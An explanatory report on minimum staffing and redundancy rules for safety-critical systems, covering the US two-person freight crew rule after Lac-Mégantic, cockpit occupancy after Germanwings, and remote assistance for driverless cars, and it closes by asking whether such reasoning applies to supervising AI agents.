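# Minimum staffing and redundancy requirements for safety-critical AI deployments

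## What minimum staffing rules require and why they exist

Federal regulation normally requires a freight train in the United States to carry a crew of two. Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 to remotely assist its fleet of some 3,000 driverless taxis, by its own count in *Advice, not control* (2026). Many of those taxis drive in California, where no law ties the number of remote staff to the size of the fleet.

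The train regulation is a minimum staffing rule, a binding requirement that at least a stated number of qualified people be on duty while a system runs. Similar rules apply to airliners and nuclear reactor control rooms. *Minimum Staff Complement* (2011) quotes the Canadian nuclear regulator's definition, the "minimum number of qualified workers who must be present at all times" both to run the plant safely and to respond to an emergency. A company may choose to roster extra people or follow its own crewing customs, and it can stop doing so at any time as long as it still meets the legal minimum.

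How close a person must be to the machine to count as on duty varies a good deal. Canadian reactor licences specify staff who must always be on site, as Dolecki and McRobbie explain in *Minimum Shift Complement*. On a moving American freight train, the crewmember who is not driving may ride anywhere outside the locomotive cab, provided they stay on the train unless their work requires stepping off, can still do that work, and can talk directly with the engineer (eCFR, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, 2024). Some of Waymo's assistants work in a different country from the cars.

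The general case for setting minimum staffing by law is that operators may have too little reason to maintain it themselves. An operator pays for the extra person every day, though on most days that person makes no difference. The accident that person might prevent is rare, and much of the harm falls on people outside the company, such as passengers or the neighbours of a railway line. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) gives a more practical reason. Without a standing rule, the agency could address crew cuts only one at a time, either by emergency order, potentially after a serious accident, or when it happened to be reviewing a passenger railroad's emergency plan.

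Staffing rules also affect jobs. The service workers' union SEIU sponsored SB 1246, a California bill on driverless cars that, in the version legislators considered in June 2026, would have set a minimum number of remote staff for a given number of vehicles. The industry's trade association opposed it and asked the legislature to wait and see how existing duties worked, according to the bill analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). A staffing minimum guarantees jobs for workers and adds to employers' wage bills, so neither side's account of what the extra staff do for safety can be taken on trust.

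### Five jobs for an extra person

A second person may be there to take over if the first collapses or falls ill, catch the first person's errors, share the workload, prevent deliberate misuse, or take physical action in an emergency. Headcount alone does not show which of these jobs the second person can do, and someone well placed for one may be useless for another.

Taking over requires skill and access to the controls, but not constant attention. On a long flight, a relief pilot asleep in a bunk can replace a colleague who falls ill, but cannot catch that colleague's mistakes while asleep. How quickly someone must take over depends on whether the machine can stop safely. A train can, so American freight railroads that run one-person crews under the main exceptions to the federal rule must fit the locomotive with a working alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer fails to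 respond to it. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so a person or an automated system has to land it.

To catch a colleague's errors, a second person must look at the same evidence and be independent enough to disagree. Two radiologists who each read the same breast scan may pick up what the other missed, but the second reading adds to the department's workload. When a second person is there to reduce the workload, checking tends to suffer. Two air traffic controllers who divide a busy stretch of airspace each handle fewer aircraft, but neither is watching the other's.

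Protection against deliberate misuse works differently, by ensuring that no one can do the task alone. If a vault opens only when two people turn separate keys, one dishonest employee can't open it, but the vault also stays shut if one key holder collapses. A backup pilot, by contrast, is valuable because either pilot can do the whole job alone. Two people can't protect the same task against both misuse and the loss of one person, so a bank that wants both protections needs a third key holder.

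Some work also has to be done by hand. From July 2028, companies that run driverless cars in California must send technicians to certain incidents, and these technicians must be able to move or tow a vehicle themselves (The Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026). They can clear a stalled car from in front of a fire station, but they arrive too late to prevent the stall.

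A regulator's requirements for operating without a second person sometimes indicate what it thinks that person is for. American freight railroads with one-person crews under those same exceptions must have operating rules for at least six situations, which are a release of hazardous material, an accident, a derailment, a disabled train, a call from emergency services to clear a blocked road crossing, and the illness or injury of the lone crewmember. Most of the emergencies on this list require someone to work on the ground. The list does not include a misread signal. Elsewhere, the same text requires a dispatcher to confirm that the train has stopped before radioing certain orders, which reduces workload by sparing a lone engineer from writing them down while driving. A railroad could therefore satisfy these particular conditions without replacing the second crewmember's role in catching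 errors, though this does not prove that second crewmembers catch none.

### Four ways to write the rule

Legislators and regulators have written staffing requirements in four forms:

- A fixed-number rule states a headcount, such as two crew members per train.
- A ratio rule ties the number of people to the number of things they look after, as in the June 2026 version of SB 1246, which would have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five driverless passenger vehicles.
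- A response-capacity rule states what staff must manage to do and leaves the headcount to the operator, as California has done since 1 July 2026 by giving driverless-car companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency services.
- Under analysis-based staffing, the operator proposes a headcount and justifies it by task analysis and tests, and a regulator approves it.

A response-capacity rule does not strictly meet the definition above because it sets no number of people. It belongs with the others because legislators use it to solve the same problem, sometimes within the life of one bill. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) carries a summary of the bill as signed on 30 September 2026. The summary lists no staffing ratio, but it does list a duty to keep enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that may run at once.

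An inspector can check a fixed number by counting, but a two-person minimum is the same for short and very long trains, and for flat and mountainous lines. Exceptions partly address this. An American railroad that seeks special approval for a one-person crew must give the regulator enough information to judge whether the operation is "as safe or safer" than it would be with two people. Under an equivalence test like this, a smaller crew is lawful only if someone has shown that it is as safe as the standard one.

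A ratio requires more staff as the fleet grows, which a fixed minimum does not. Setting a ratio also means assuming that each vehicle needs about the same amount of help and that the vehicles do not all need it in the same minute. Response-capacity rules regulate the result directly, but only the result that the drafters thought to measure. A rule on how quickly staff answer calls, for example, does not ensure that someone who answers in 29 seconds can get the car out of the road.

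The analysis-based form requires the most work from both the regulator and the operator. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.2.5, Minimum Staff Complement* gives operators guidance on how to demonstrate that enough qualified workers will be present. According to Dolecki and McRobbie, the analysis and its validation show that the operator can control, cool and contain the reactor after any credible event. The resulting staffing number is only as reliable as the list of events analysed, because no staff are set aside for an event that nobody thought credible.

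### When two people do not count as two

All four forms are based on the engineering idea of redundancy, which means having more than one person or part able to do a job, so that one failure does not lead to an accident. A second pump or a second pilot is redundant in this sense. Unlike in ordinary speech, the word does not imply that the spare is unnecessary.

A second checker helps most when the two checkers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that each misses one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, the pair will miss about one fault in a hundred. If the second simply accepts whatever the first decided, the pair will miss one in ten, the same as a single checker. Dependence is the degree to which one person's error makes the same error by a second person more likely. It can come from sharing a misleading display, deferring to a senior colleague, or knowing that somebody else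 has already looked. Real pairs fall between the two extremes, and a staffing rule that specifies only the number of people doesn't account for how dependent they are.

Safeguards can fail together even when one person's error doesn't lead to another's. In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several supposedly separate safeguards or machines. For example, two pumps on one power supply will both stop if that supply fails, however well each pump is built. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), operating records and risk assessments from commercial nuclear plants lead to the general conclusion that such failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because a single cause can defeat the redundancy built into them.

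During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. A staff large enough to handle cars that get stuck one at a time may be far too small when a single event strands hundreds. Trains don't face this problem in the same form because each carries its own two-person crew.

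### When the person watches a machine

In the older cases, one person backs up another, but in the newer ones a person backs up software, which introduces the risk of automation bias. This is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without checking them enough. A doctor may follow a wrong suggestion from the software, or may overlook a tumour because the software didn't flag it. Either way, the human check is weakest when the software is wrong, which is when it matters most. The problem resembles dependence between two people, except that software never looks tired or doubtful.

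What a person can do about an error depends on their post, and driverless vehicles have two posts that are easy to confuse. A remote assistant advises a vehicle while its software keeps driving, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it from afar. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a regulation of the California Department of Motor Vehicles, makes the same distinction. It allows an assistant to supply information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, to give it a revised goal, or to alert it to the need to come to a safe stop. Anyone who performs part of the driving in real time is a remote driver. Under the signed version of SB 1246, only remote drivers must be located in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

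Waymo describes its staff as assistants. They respond to specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice, and they do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They can therefore help only with problems the software has detected, because an undetected error produces no request.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, with little or no human input between steps. An agent told to tidy a company's customer records might search the database, write a small program to find duplicates, run it and delete several thousand entries before any employee starts reading its log. An agent has no cab for a crew member to ride in, and its work has no obvious unit, like a train or a shift, for which a legislator could require a certain number of people. A company can also run many copies of one agent at once, all with the same flaws,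 which makes common-cause failures possible.

The proposal to put a person in charge of safety-critical AI systems rests on the same reasoning as rules requiring a second person on trains. Whether that reasoning applies to AI depends on what the extra person does for safety, and whether they can still do it when the system they supervise is fast, copied many times and hard to follow.

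## Freight trains: the two-person crew after Lac-Mégantic

The American rule on train crews grew out of an accident in Canada. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil for the night on a downhill stretch of main track at Nantes, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes, left the lead locomotive running to keep up the air pressure for the locomotives' other brakes, and took a taxi to his hotel. The locomotive, which had run badly during the trip, caught fire later that night. Firefighters shut it down in keeping with railway instructions, and the air began to leak away. At about one in the morning the train started to roll. It travelled 7.2 miles, reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The derailment killed 47 people and spilled about six million litres of oil, much of which burned.

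Investigators could not determine whether a second crew member would have made a difference. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* covers two decisions that a colleague might have changed: how to secure the train and whether to leave a smoking locomotive running.

Tests showed that one person could set enough hand brakes in a reasonable time. The company's instructions required nine and the engineer set seven, but even nine would not have held the train once the air pressure fell. He could have discovered this by releasing the air brakes and checking whether the hand brakes held the train by themselves. He left the locomotives' air brakes on during the check, so it couldn't show whether the hand brakes were enough. The board thought he would probably have missed the problem even with a colleague present, but its survey of the company's trains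 found that two-person crews set the minimum number of hand brakes more consistently than lone engineers.

The engineer had asked for a second opinion about the locomotive. He called a traffic controller in Bangor, Maine, and said the smoke would probably settle by itself, and they agreed to leave it until morning. Only the taxi driver, who had oil droplets landing on his windshield, questioned the decision. The controller had only the engineer's description to go on, so his judgement depended heavily on the engineer's. A conductor at the trackside would have seen the smoke for himself, though he might also have deferred to the engineer.

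The board listed 18 causes and contributing factors, and crew size was not among them. It did criticise how the railway had introduced one-person crews. The company's risk assessment focused on moving trains and overlooked the risks of one person securing a parked train. Engineers were supposed to get about four hours of training, but often got only a session within the hour before their first solo departure. Canadian railways had not needed an exemption to run one-person trains since 2008, and the board warned that without rules or official approval, these trains might lack necessary defences. It also noted that railways elsewhere run one-person trains safely when they identify and address the risks.

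According to Thomas, in *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster*, the final report's only new recommendation, apart from better oversight by the regulator, was to secure parked trains carrying dangerous goods with chocks, derails or advanced brakes. The siding beside the parked train had a derail, which throws a runaway vehicle off the track, but the company was using that siding to store other cars. A physical barrier would have worked regardless of the crew's size.

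### From committee to court

American train crews had shrunk from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and no federal regulation set a minimum. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit decision that upheld the crew rule, describes how a federal minimum came about. In August 2013, a month after Lac-Mégantic, the Federal Railroad Administration asked its safety advisory committee to review whether crew staffing affected safety.

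While the committee was working, a crude-oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three, and the agency credited a crew with "heroic actions" that kept the fire from getting out of control. The response was evidence that extra crew members are useful after an accident, but neither train had a one-person crew for comparison. The agency later argued that one crew member with a well-planned emergency procedure could have achieved the same result. The committee's working group reached no consensus by its deadline of 1 April 2014.

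In March 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Staffing* proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions for operations that the agency believed posed no significant safety risk. The agency admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. It withdrew the proposal in May 2019, giving that lack of data as a reason, and declared that states could not set minimum crew sizes.

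In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, annulled the withdrawal. It held that the declaration about the states had in effect made the withdrawal a nationwide one-person crew rule, which nobody could have foreseen from a proposal to require two. It also found that the agency had failed to address the safety concerns that commenters raised and had given no safety or economic justification for overriding state laws. The court did not hold that the agency had to require two people.

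The agency tried again in July 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 per cent of them in favour. That percentage reflects who chose to comment, so it is weak evidence about safety. The final rule took effect on 10 June 2024. The agency expects this rule, too, to override state crew laws, which it says would otherwise subject railroads to different requirements in each state. When six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, sixteen states nevertheless filed a brief supporting the agency, and a union of train workers joined the case on its side. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected every challenge by two votes to one.

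### What the regulation requires

The two-person default and its exceptions are in sections 218.121 to 218.137 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Anyone who breaks a railroad's internal rules for implementing the regulation, including an individual employee, also breaks federal law.

The requirement has several exceptions. Passenger railroads may keep one-person operations that they established before June 2024 under an approved emergency plan. The rule also exempts some tourist trains and urban rapid transit lines, trains moving empty passenger cars, and freight trains passing through a mine's loading point at 10 miles per hour or less on track closed off from the main network. Work trains of up to 4,000 tons, helper locomotives and locomotives travelling without cars may run with one person if the railroad meets certain safety conditions.

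An ordinary freight train can qualify for a one-person crew in three ways. Which one applies depends on the railroad's size and on whether the train carries the cargoes the agency considers most dangerous, such as large quantities of flammable liquid. Class I railroads are the largest, Class II are regional, and Class III are the roughly 600 short lines.

| Route | Who can use it | Most dangerous cargoes | Agency's role |
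|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, existing operation | Class II and III railroads that had run it for at least two years before 10 June 2024 | Yes, if already part of that operation | Receives notice |
| Notice, new operation | Class II and III railroads | No | Receives notice before the first train runs |
| Special approval | Class I railroads, and smaller ones that do not qualify for a notice route | Yes, if approved | Grants or refuses a petition |

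In its notice, the railroad must describe the line, including its steep gradients and road crossings, the hours a lone crew member will work, and any technology that does a second person's tasks. For an existing operation, it must also supply up to five years of accident data. Its operating rules must state who responds to each kind of emergency and how quickly the railroad expects them to arrive. A lone engineer must normally call in before entering a tunnel or anywhere else likely to cut off the radio, and the railroad must decide in advance when lost contact will trigger a search and rescue.

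The exception for existing operations is generous for a rule that began as a response to Lac-Mégantic. A short line that had carried crude oil with lone engineers for two years before the rule took effect could continue after giving notice and meeting the conditions. The agency regarded two years as a reasonably long safety record, but disasters on the scale of Lac-Mégantic are so rare that two years without one is little evidence of how likely they are.

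All three routes require an alerter. When this device detects no use of the controls for a set period, it sounds and flashes a series of alarms before it brakes the train. Federal standards set this period at 110 to 130 seconds for a locomotive moving below 20 miles per hour. Earlier rules required alerters only on locomotives that ran faster than 25 miles per hour. The crew rule extended the requirement to slower freight trains with one-person crews, but trains limited to 25 miles per hour may use a simpler device. Railroads with existing operations had until 9 June 2026 to comply.

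An alerter does one of a second crew member's jobs, stopping the train if the engineer collapses. The Federal Railroad Administration identified an accident caused by such a collapse as the type its rule could make less likely, "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred". An alerter does not correct an awake engineer's mistakes or monitor a parked train after the engineer has gone to bed.

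### The "as safe or safer" test

To pass the "as safe or safer" test for special approval, a railroad begins with a risk assessment. It identifies the hazards of moving to a one-person crew, calculates the risk from each, plans countermeasures and recalculates the risks. It must then state, with evidence, that the operation would meet the test once the full plan is in place. The agency publishes the petition and takes public comments for 60 days. It normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition and can attach conditions. A railroad with approval submits safety and operating data every year.

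The 2022 proposal had used a vaguer standard, "consistent with railroad safety", and the agency said that comparison with a two-person crew gave a clearer baseline. But nobody has measured that baseline. Even with national accident reports, the agency had been unable to determine whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones, and a railroad must now do so for a single line. Its petition must include five years of accident data from running that line with two or more people. Those years will usually include no major accident, and a railroad that has never used one-person crews on the line has no data to compare them with. The outcome will therefore depend largely on the estimates in the risk assessment and how sceptically the agency reads them.

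The railroads told the court that the test was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice" and that the agency could always find some flaw in the data. The majority dismissed this as speculation. Neither the majority nor the dissent cited any petition the agency had granted or refused, so the judges had no examples to show how demanding the test is in use. At oral argument, the agency did say it expected two people to remain the general rule.

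### Regulating without accident data

In 2019 the agency wrote that its accident data did not show that one-person operations were less safe. It knew of no earlier accident involving a one-person crew that a second crew member could have prevented, and thought such crews might have contributed to the industry's improving record. By 2024 it was calling a crew rule necessary for safety. It still had no comparison of accident rates, and relied on industry trends, research on crew work, doubts about new technology, and testimony.

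The rate of accidents caused by human factors rose 41 per cent, from 0.95 per million train-miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. But most American trains carry at least two people, and both sides in the case agreed that every Class I main-line train does. Unless the small share of one-person trains accounts for the increase, which the agency did not claim, it happened mostly on trains that already had a second crew member. The increase may justify caution about further changes, as the agency argued, but it cannot show that one-person crews are more dangerous.

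The agency also pointed out that some freight trains are now nearly three miles long and that longer trains are harder to handle. Judge Branch, who dissented, traced this claim to a study that was published in the same month as the 2019 withdrawal and used data ending in 2017. The study therefore did not show that the trend was new since the agency's earlier decision. She added that the agency had not explained why a larger crew would reduce the risks of a longer train.

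The agency's more specific argument was that a lone engineer could not secure a train with hand brakes without violating the railroad's air-brake and train-handling requirements. Canadian tests after Lac-Mégantic had found that one person could physically secure the train at Nantes, so the American argument seems to rest more on required procedures than on what one person can do.

The research consisted of six reports that the agency had already considered before 2019. They describe the engineer and conductor as a team that shares knowledge and mental work, and they examine fatigue and the demands that new control systems place on a conductor. None provided data showing that two-person crews have fewer accidents. In 2019 the agency concluded that the reports were not a sufficient basis for a rule, but in 2024 it concluded that it had given the safety concerns they raised too little weight.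 Studies of this kind can describe what a second person contributes, but experiments on pairs of operators are needed to measure how often one catches the other's errors.

A new technology, positive train control, made the comparison harder. It is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from speeding, entry into track work zones and movement through wrongly set switches. A watchful conductor might catch some of the errors that lead to these events, so a second person probably adds less on a line where the system works. The agency replied that the system sometimes fails or goes out of service, and listed eight safety functions that a conductor performs and the system does not.

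In testimony, one former engineer described sounding the horn and bell at a young child on the track, without effect, until his conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Others described conductors who helped to open a blocked crossing for an ambulance. Accounts like these show that a second person sometimes saves a life, and how, which accident statistics rarely do, but they can't show how often it happens. They are also one-sided, because an engineer who avoided an accident by being alone and undistracted would probably never know it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada noted that some railways claim lone engineers are more attentive, but it also listed fatigue, shortcuts and the loss of mutual checking among the demonstrated risks of working alone.

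The majority held that the agency did not need accident statistics. Congress had told it to issue safety rules "as necessary", which the judges read as giving it discretion over when to act. Courts reviewing such a decision ask only whether it was reasonable and reasonably explained. Major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and requiring statistical certainty would force the agency to wait until enough one-person trains had crashed. The majority quoted an earlier decision: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." It also noted that the railroads had produced no evidence that a second person makes trains less safe, or that crew size has no effect.

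In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, recommended that accident forms record how many people were in the controlling cab, and that the agency use this data to evaluate crew rules. The railroads' narrower complaint was that the agency should have collected the data before issuing the rule. The majority replied that the Board had never asked the agency to delay a rule while it did so, and that the form already recorded how many crew members were on the train.

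Judge Branch objected mainly that the agency had reversed its own findings on largely the same evidence. An agency must explain why when its new findings contradict old ones, and she thought that giving more weight to the same six reports did not explain the reversal. The majority answered that the Ninth Circuit had annulled the 2019 withdrawal, so there was no existing policy to depart from, and that the agency's reasons were adequate in any case. Judge Branch pointed out that the agency had described the 2024 rule as a change of position.

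She is right that the evidence on crew size had barely improved, but the burden of that uncertainty had shifted. In 2021 the lack of data counted against an agency trying to clear the way for one-person crews nationwide. In 2026 it did not stop the same agency from making two people the default, and a railroad seeking special approval now has to overcome it. Placing the burden on railroads is defensible when an accident can destroy the centre of a town. It would be easier to defend if the rule also produced the missing evidence, as the agency hopes, but annual reports come only from railroads that win special approval, so a strict test will generate few of them. Many existing one-person trains run on smaller railroads with simpler operations, so even good data showing a low accident rate there would be weak evidence about the safety of a three-mile train on a busy main line.

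### What the second wage costs

The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate covers alerters, operating rules, notices, risk assessments, annual reports and government administration, but not the wages of second crew members. The agency reasoned that railroads already running two-person trains would see no change, and that others could avoid the expense by using the exceptions or obtaining approval.

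The railroads argued that lost wage savings were the largest cost. They had trouble proving this because the figures they cited were estimates for the 2016 proposal, which would have banned one-person crews from carrying certain hazardous materials without exception. They also argued that leaving out wages largely explained why the agency's estimate had fallen from as much as $27.7 million in 2016. The majority found that net wages made up only $2.01 million of the earlier figure, less than a tenth of the fall. It added that the statute did not require the agency to weigh costs the way the railroads wanted.

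Judge Branch accepted that the law required no cost-benefit analysis, but held that an agency which chooses to do one cannot leave out an obvious cost. The cost here is the second crew member's wage, which a railroad that wants one-person crews must keep paying while it waits for a decision, and for longer if the agency refuses. She has the better argument on the economics. Apart from its conditions on one-person trains, the rule improves safety only on trains where the railroad would otherwise have cut the crew, and those are the same trains on which it keeps paying the second wage. The wage cost and the safety benefit are therefore both small if almost no railroad would have made the cut, and could both be large if many would have. The agency did not put a monetary value on the benefits either, because it lacked the data, so its analysis cannot show whether the second crew member is worth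 the cost.

### Trains with nobody aboard

Federal rail regulations do not explicitly require a human operator, but the agency wrote them assuming that a person would be driving. Industry groups objected that a crew rule would discourage automation while the government was promoting self-driving trucks. Research commissioned by the Association of American Railroads, which represents the major freight railroads, suggested that linking trucks into automated convoys could cut trucking costs by 29 per cent (a mid-range estimate) and shift freight from rail to road.

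The agency's reply appears in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* (2024), an unofficial copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. The agency said that the rule does not regulate autonomous operation and that the commenters had assumed technology that was not ready. Most of them relied on positive train control, which then governed about 42 per cent of the national network and, even in enhanced versions, did not perform every necessary task. The agency wrote that no American railroad had yet made the case for a system reliable enough to run with no crew, or with one person whose main duty would be to hit the emergency brake if the automation failed.

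A railroad can replace the second crew member with automation through the ordinary special-approval process, and its petition must describe any technology that takes over that person's tasks. To remove the last person as well, the railroad would need a separate waiver from the two-person requirement itself, with a safety justification. If the technology did not comply with other safety regulations, the railroad would also need waivers from those or have to persuade the agency to rewrite them.

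The Federal Railroad Administration excludes any train run by a "remote control operator" from the crew-size rule. The agency is also funding research on using remotely controlled locomotives for switching work out on the line, with no crew in the controlling cab.

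## Airline cockpits: the second person after Germanwings and the case for one pilot

People often confuse the rule that sets how many pilots an airline must put on a flight with the practice of never leaving anyone alone in the cockpit. Under that practice, when one pilot goes to the toilet, a flight attendant usually comes in until the pilot returns.

The two-pilot requirement is a fixed-number rule. In the United States, section 121.385 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations reads "The minimum pilot crew is two pilots", and the airline must name one pilot in command and the other second in command. The airline must also carry a larger crew if the aircraft's approved manual requires one, and one person can't fill two licensed roles at once. Regulators set the manual's figure when they certify the aircraft. The code's criteria include the workload of navigation and communication,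 how far automation can isolate a fault without the crew's help, and the incapacitation of a crew member.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises the European equivalent, which requires two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Only certain turboprops may fly with one. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Either pilot may also leave for the toilet, so a flight can comply with the two-pilot rule while one pilot is alone behind the locked cockpit door.

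### From three to two

Airliners used to carry a third crew member, the flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Boeing designed the 737 with more automation than earlier airliners, but still required three people on the first ones in the late 1960s. This was partly because of the policy of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), an American union. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the union wanted the extra person in case a pilot became incapacitated or the workload rose sharply, for example during a diversion or after an instrument failure. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly its 737s with three people until 1981. Boeing later designed the 757 for two pilots, but its launch customer, Eastern Air Lines, agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew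 airliner*.

The dispute reached the White House after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for a crew of two in August 1980. A deal with ALPA averted a walkout in March 1981, and the president then appointed the three-member President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981). He asked it to review the FAA's decision and advise on two-person crews for the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and other new jets. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the task force concluded two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely without a third.

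ALPA now accepts that testing proved the two-person crew safe. The current dispute over flying with one pilot raises the same concerns about incapacitation and workload, but the 1981 conclusion about two-person crews is weak support for single-pilot flight. Without a flight engineer, a cockpit still has two people who can check each other's work, and either can land the aircraft. With one pilot, automation or ground staff would have to check the pilot's work and land the aircraft if the pilot couldn't.

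### Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew, including the two pilots the law required. The captain left the cockpit soon after the aircraft reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, the lowest altitude he could select.

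According to *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French accident investigator, BEA, air traffic controllers called the aircraft repeatedly and got no answer. Someone outside the cockpit pressed the entry buzzer, then called on the interphone, knocked, and finally struck the door hard enough for the cockpit microphones to record the blows. The co-pilot kept it locked. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. On the outbound flight that morning, also while alone in the cockpit, the co-pilot had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times, possibly as a rehearsal.

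The door withstood the blows because regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They had provided for emergency access from outside in case the pilots were incapacitated, but they had not fully considered a threat from a pilot inside.

BEA attributed the crash to the co-pilot's deliberate act and to a failure of medical certification, which relied on pilots to report their own decline in health. It did not list crew size as a cause. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the airline or the authorities that he was unfit to fly.

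### A recommendation made, softened and restored

Three days after the crash, the European aviation regulator, now called the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), issued a temporary recommendation that airlines reassess the risks of a pilot leaving the cockpit. Based on that assessment, they should keep at least two authorised people there at all times or adopt "other equivalent mitigating measures". The recommendation was not binding, so it was not strictly a minimum staffing rule, but all German airlines introduced the two-person practice at short notice.

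In July 2015 an EASA task force advised keeping the recommendation and evaluating it after a year. That November a German government task force concluded that the practice increased safety, but the participating pilot and flight attendant unions suggested that airlines could drop it. The European Cockpit Association's *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a position paper from the European pilots' unions, objected that the measure had not come from a structured assessment of threats and risks, and stressed how rare such a crash was.

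EASA evaluated its recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit through an online survey, reported in *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016). A survey can collect experience with the procedure, but it cannot measure how many suicides the procedure prevents, because such events are too rare to show up in a year of flights. In July 2016 EASA loosened the recommendation. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that airlines were to assess their own risks and could then decide whether to keep two people in the cockpit. Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017 after concluding that it did not make flights safer overall.

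On 18 May 2026 EASA revised the bulletin again, reversing that relaxation and once more recommending that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. The practice remains a recommendation, unlike the requirement to have two pilots.

### What a flight attendant could prevent

According to EASA's task force, the flight attendant's role in the cockpit is limited to helping open and close the door. On flight 9525, the first recorded request to enter came more than three and a half minutes into the descent, about six and a half minutes before impact. A flight attendant who unlocked the door then could have given the captain time to recover the aircraft, provided the co-pilot did not physically prevent the door from being opened. BEA thought another person's presence might also interrupt the narrowed thinking of someone about to commit suicide.

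BEA searched accident and incident records back to 1980 for crashes that a pilot caused or may have caused deliberately, and for flights on which a crew member's mental disorder affected safety. It found 12 events before Germanwings. Four of them, shown here with Germanwings, illustrate how much the outcome depends on who is in the cockpit and when.

| Flight | Who was with the pilot | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
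| Japan Airlines, 1982 | The co-pilot, who pulled back on the controls | 24 |
| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | The co-pilot, who could not counter the captain | 44 |
| EgyptAir, 1999 | Nobody at first, then the captain, who returned and tried to recover | 217 |
| LAM (Mozambique), 2013 | Nobody, after the co-pilot went to the toilet | 33 |
| Germanwings, 2015 | Nobody, after the captain left | 150 |

Investigators could not determine why the EgyptAir co-pilot acted as he did, but in three of these five cases the fatal inputs began only once the pilot was alone, which suggests that another person's presence has some deterrent effect. In the two older cases, a qualified pilot was in the next seat and still could not prevent the crash. A flight attendant would have had even less chance. The Japan Airlines captain pushed the nose down 164 feet above the ground on final approach, when there was almost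 no time to respond, and a pilot who cannot be alone in cruise could still wait for a moment like that. A pilot can also start a descent without the flight attendant's agreement, whereas a vault with two key holders cannot be opened by one of them alone.

Critics also said the practice creates new risks, because it lets another person into the most protected part of the aircraft, and flight attendants can have mental health crises too. On an American regional flight in 2009, a passenger told the pilots that the only flight attendant was no longer coherent. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) notes that only qualified pilots should sit at the controls, so the flight attendant needs a spare seat, and only some aircraft have one that is easy to reach.

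Little evidence supported the security objection. EASA's task force noted that airlines in many countries had used the procedure extensively before 2015 without reporting problems, and the FAA knew of no related safety or security incidents. Airlines could reduce the remaining risk with extra screening and training, and by excluding temporary staff. The stronger objection is that the benefit is limited and mostly unmeasured. BEA accepted that the practice probably makes suicide more difficult, but asked for a careful assessment of its security risks.

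Changing the door would also create risks. On a JetBlue flight in 2012, the captain became incoherent and left the cockpit, and the first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. The captain who had left tried to get back in with his code before passengers restrained him. A door that a crew member could always open from outside might have saved flight 9525, but it could also have let the JetBlue captain return. Putting a toilet inside the secure area would avoid that conflict but leave passengers with one fewer. BEA made no recommendation on door design because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat.

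### How often pilots become incapacitated

Medical standards for airline pilots already assume that a second pilot is present. Some European countries use a "1% rule", under which pilots may keep flying if their chance of becoming medically incapacitated in the next year is at most 1 per cent. BEA explains the reasoning, which comes from a manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency.

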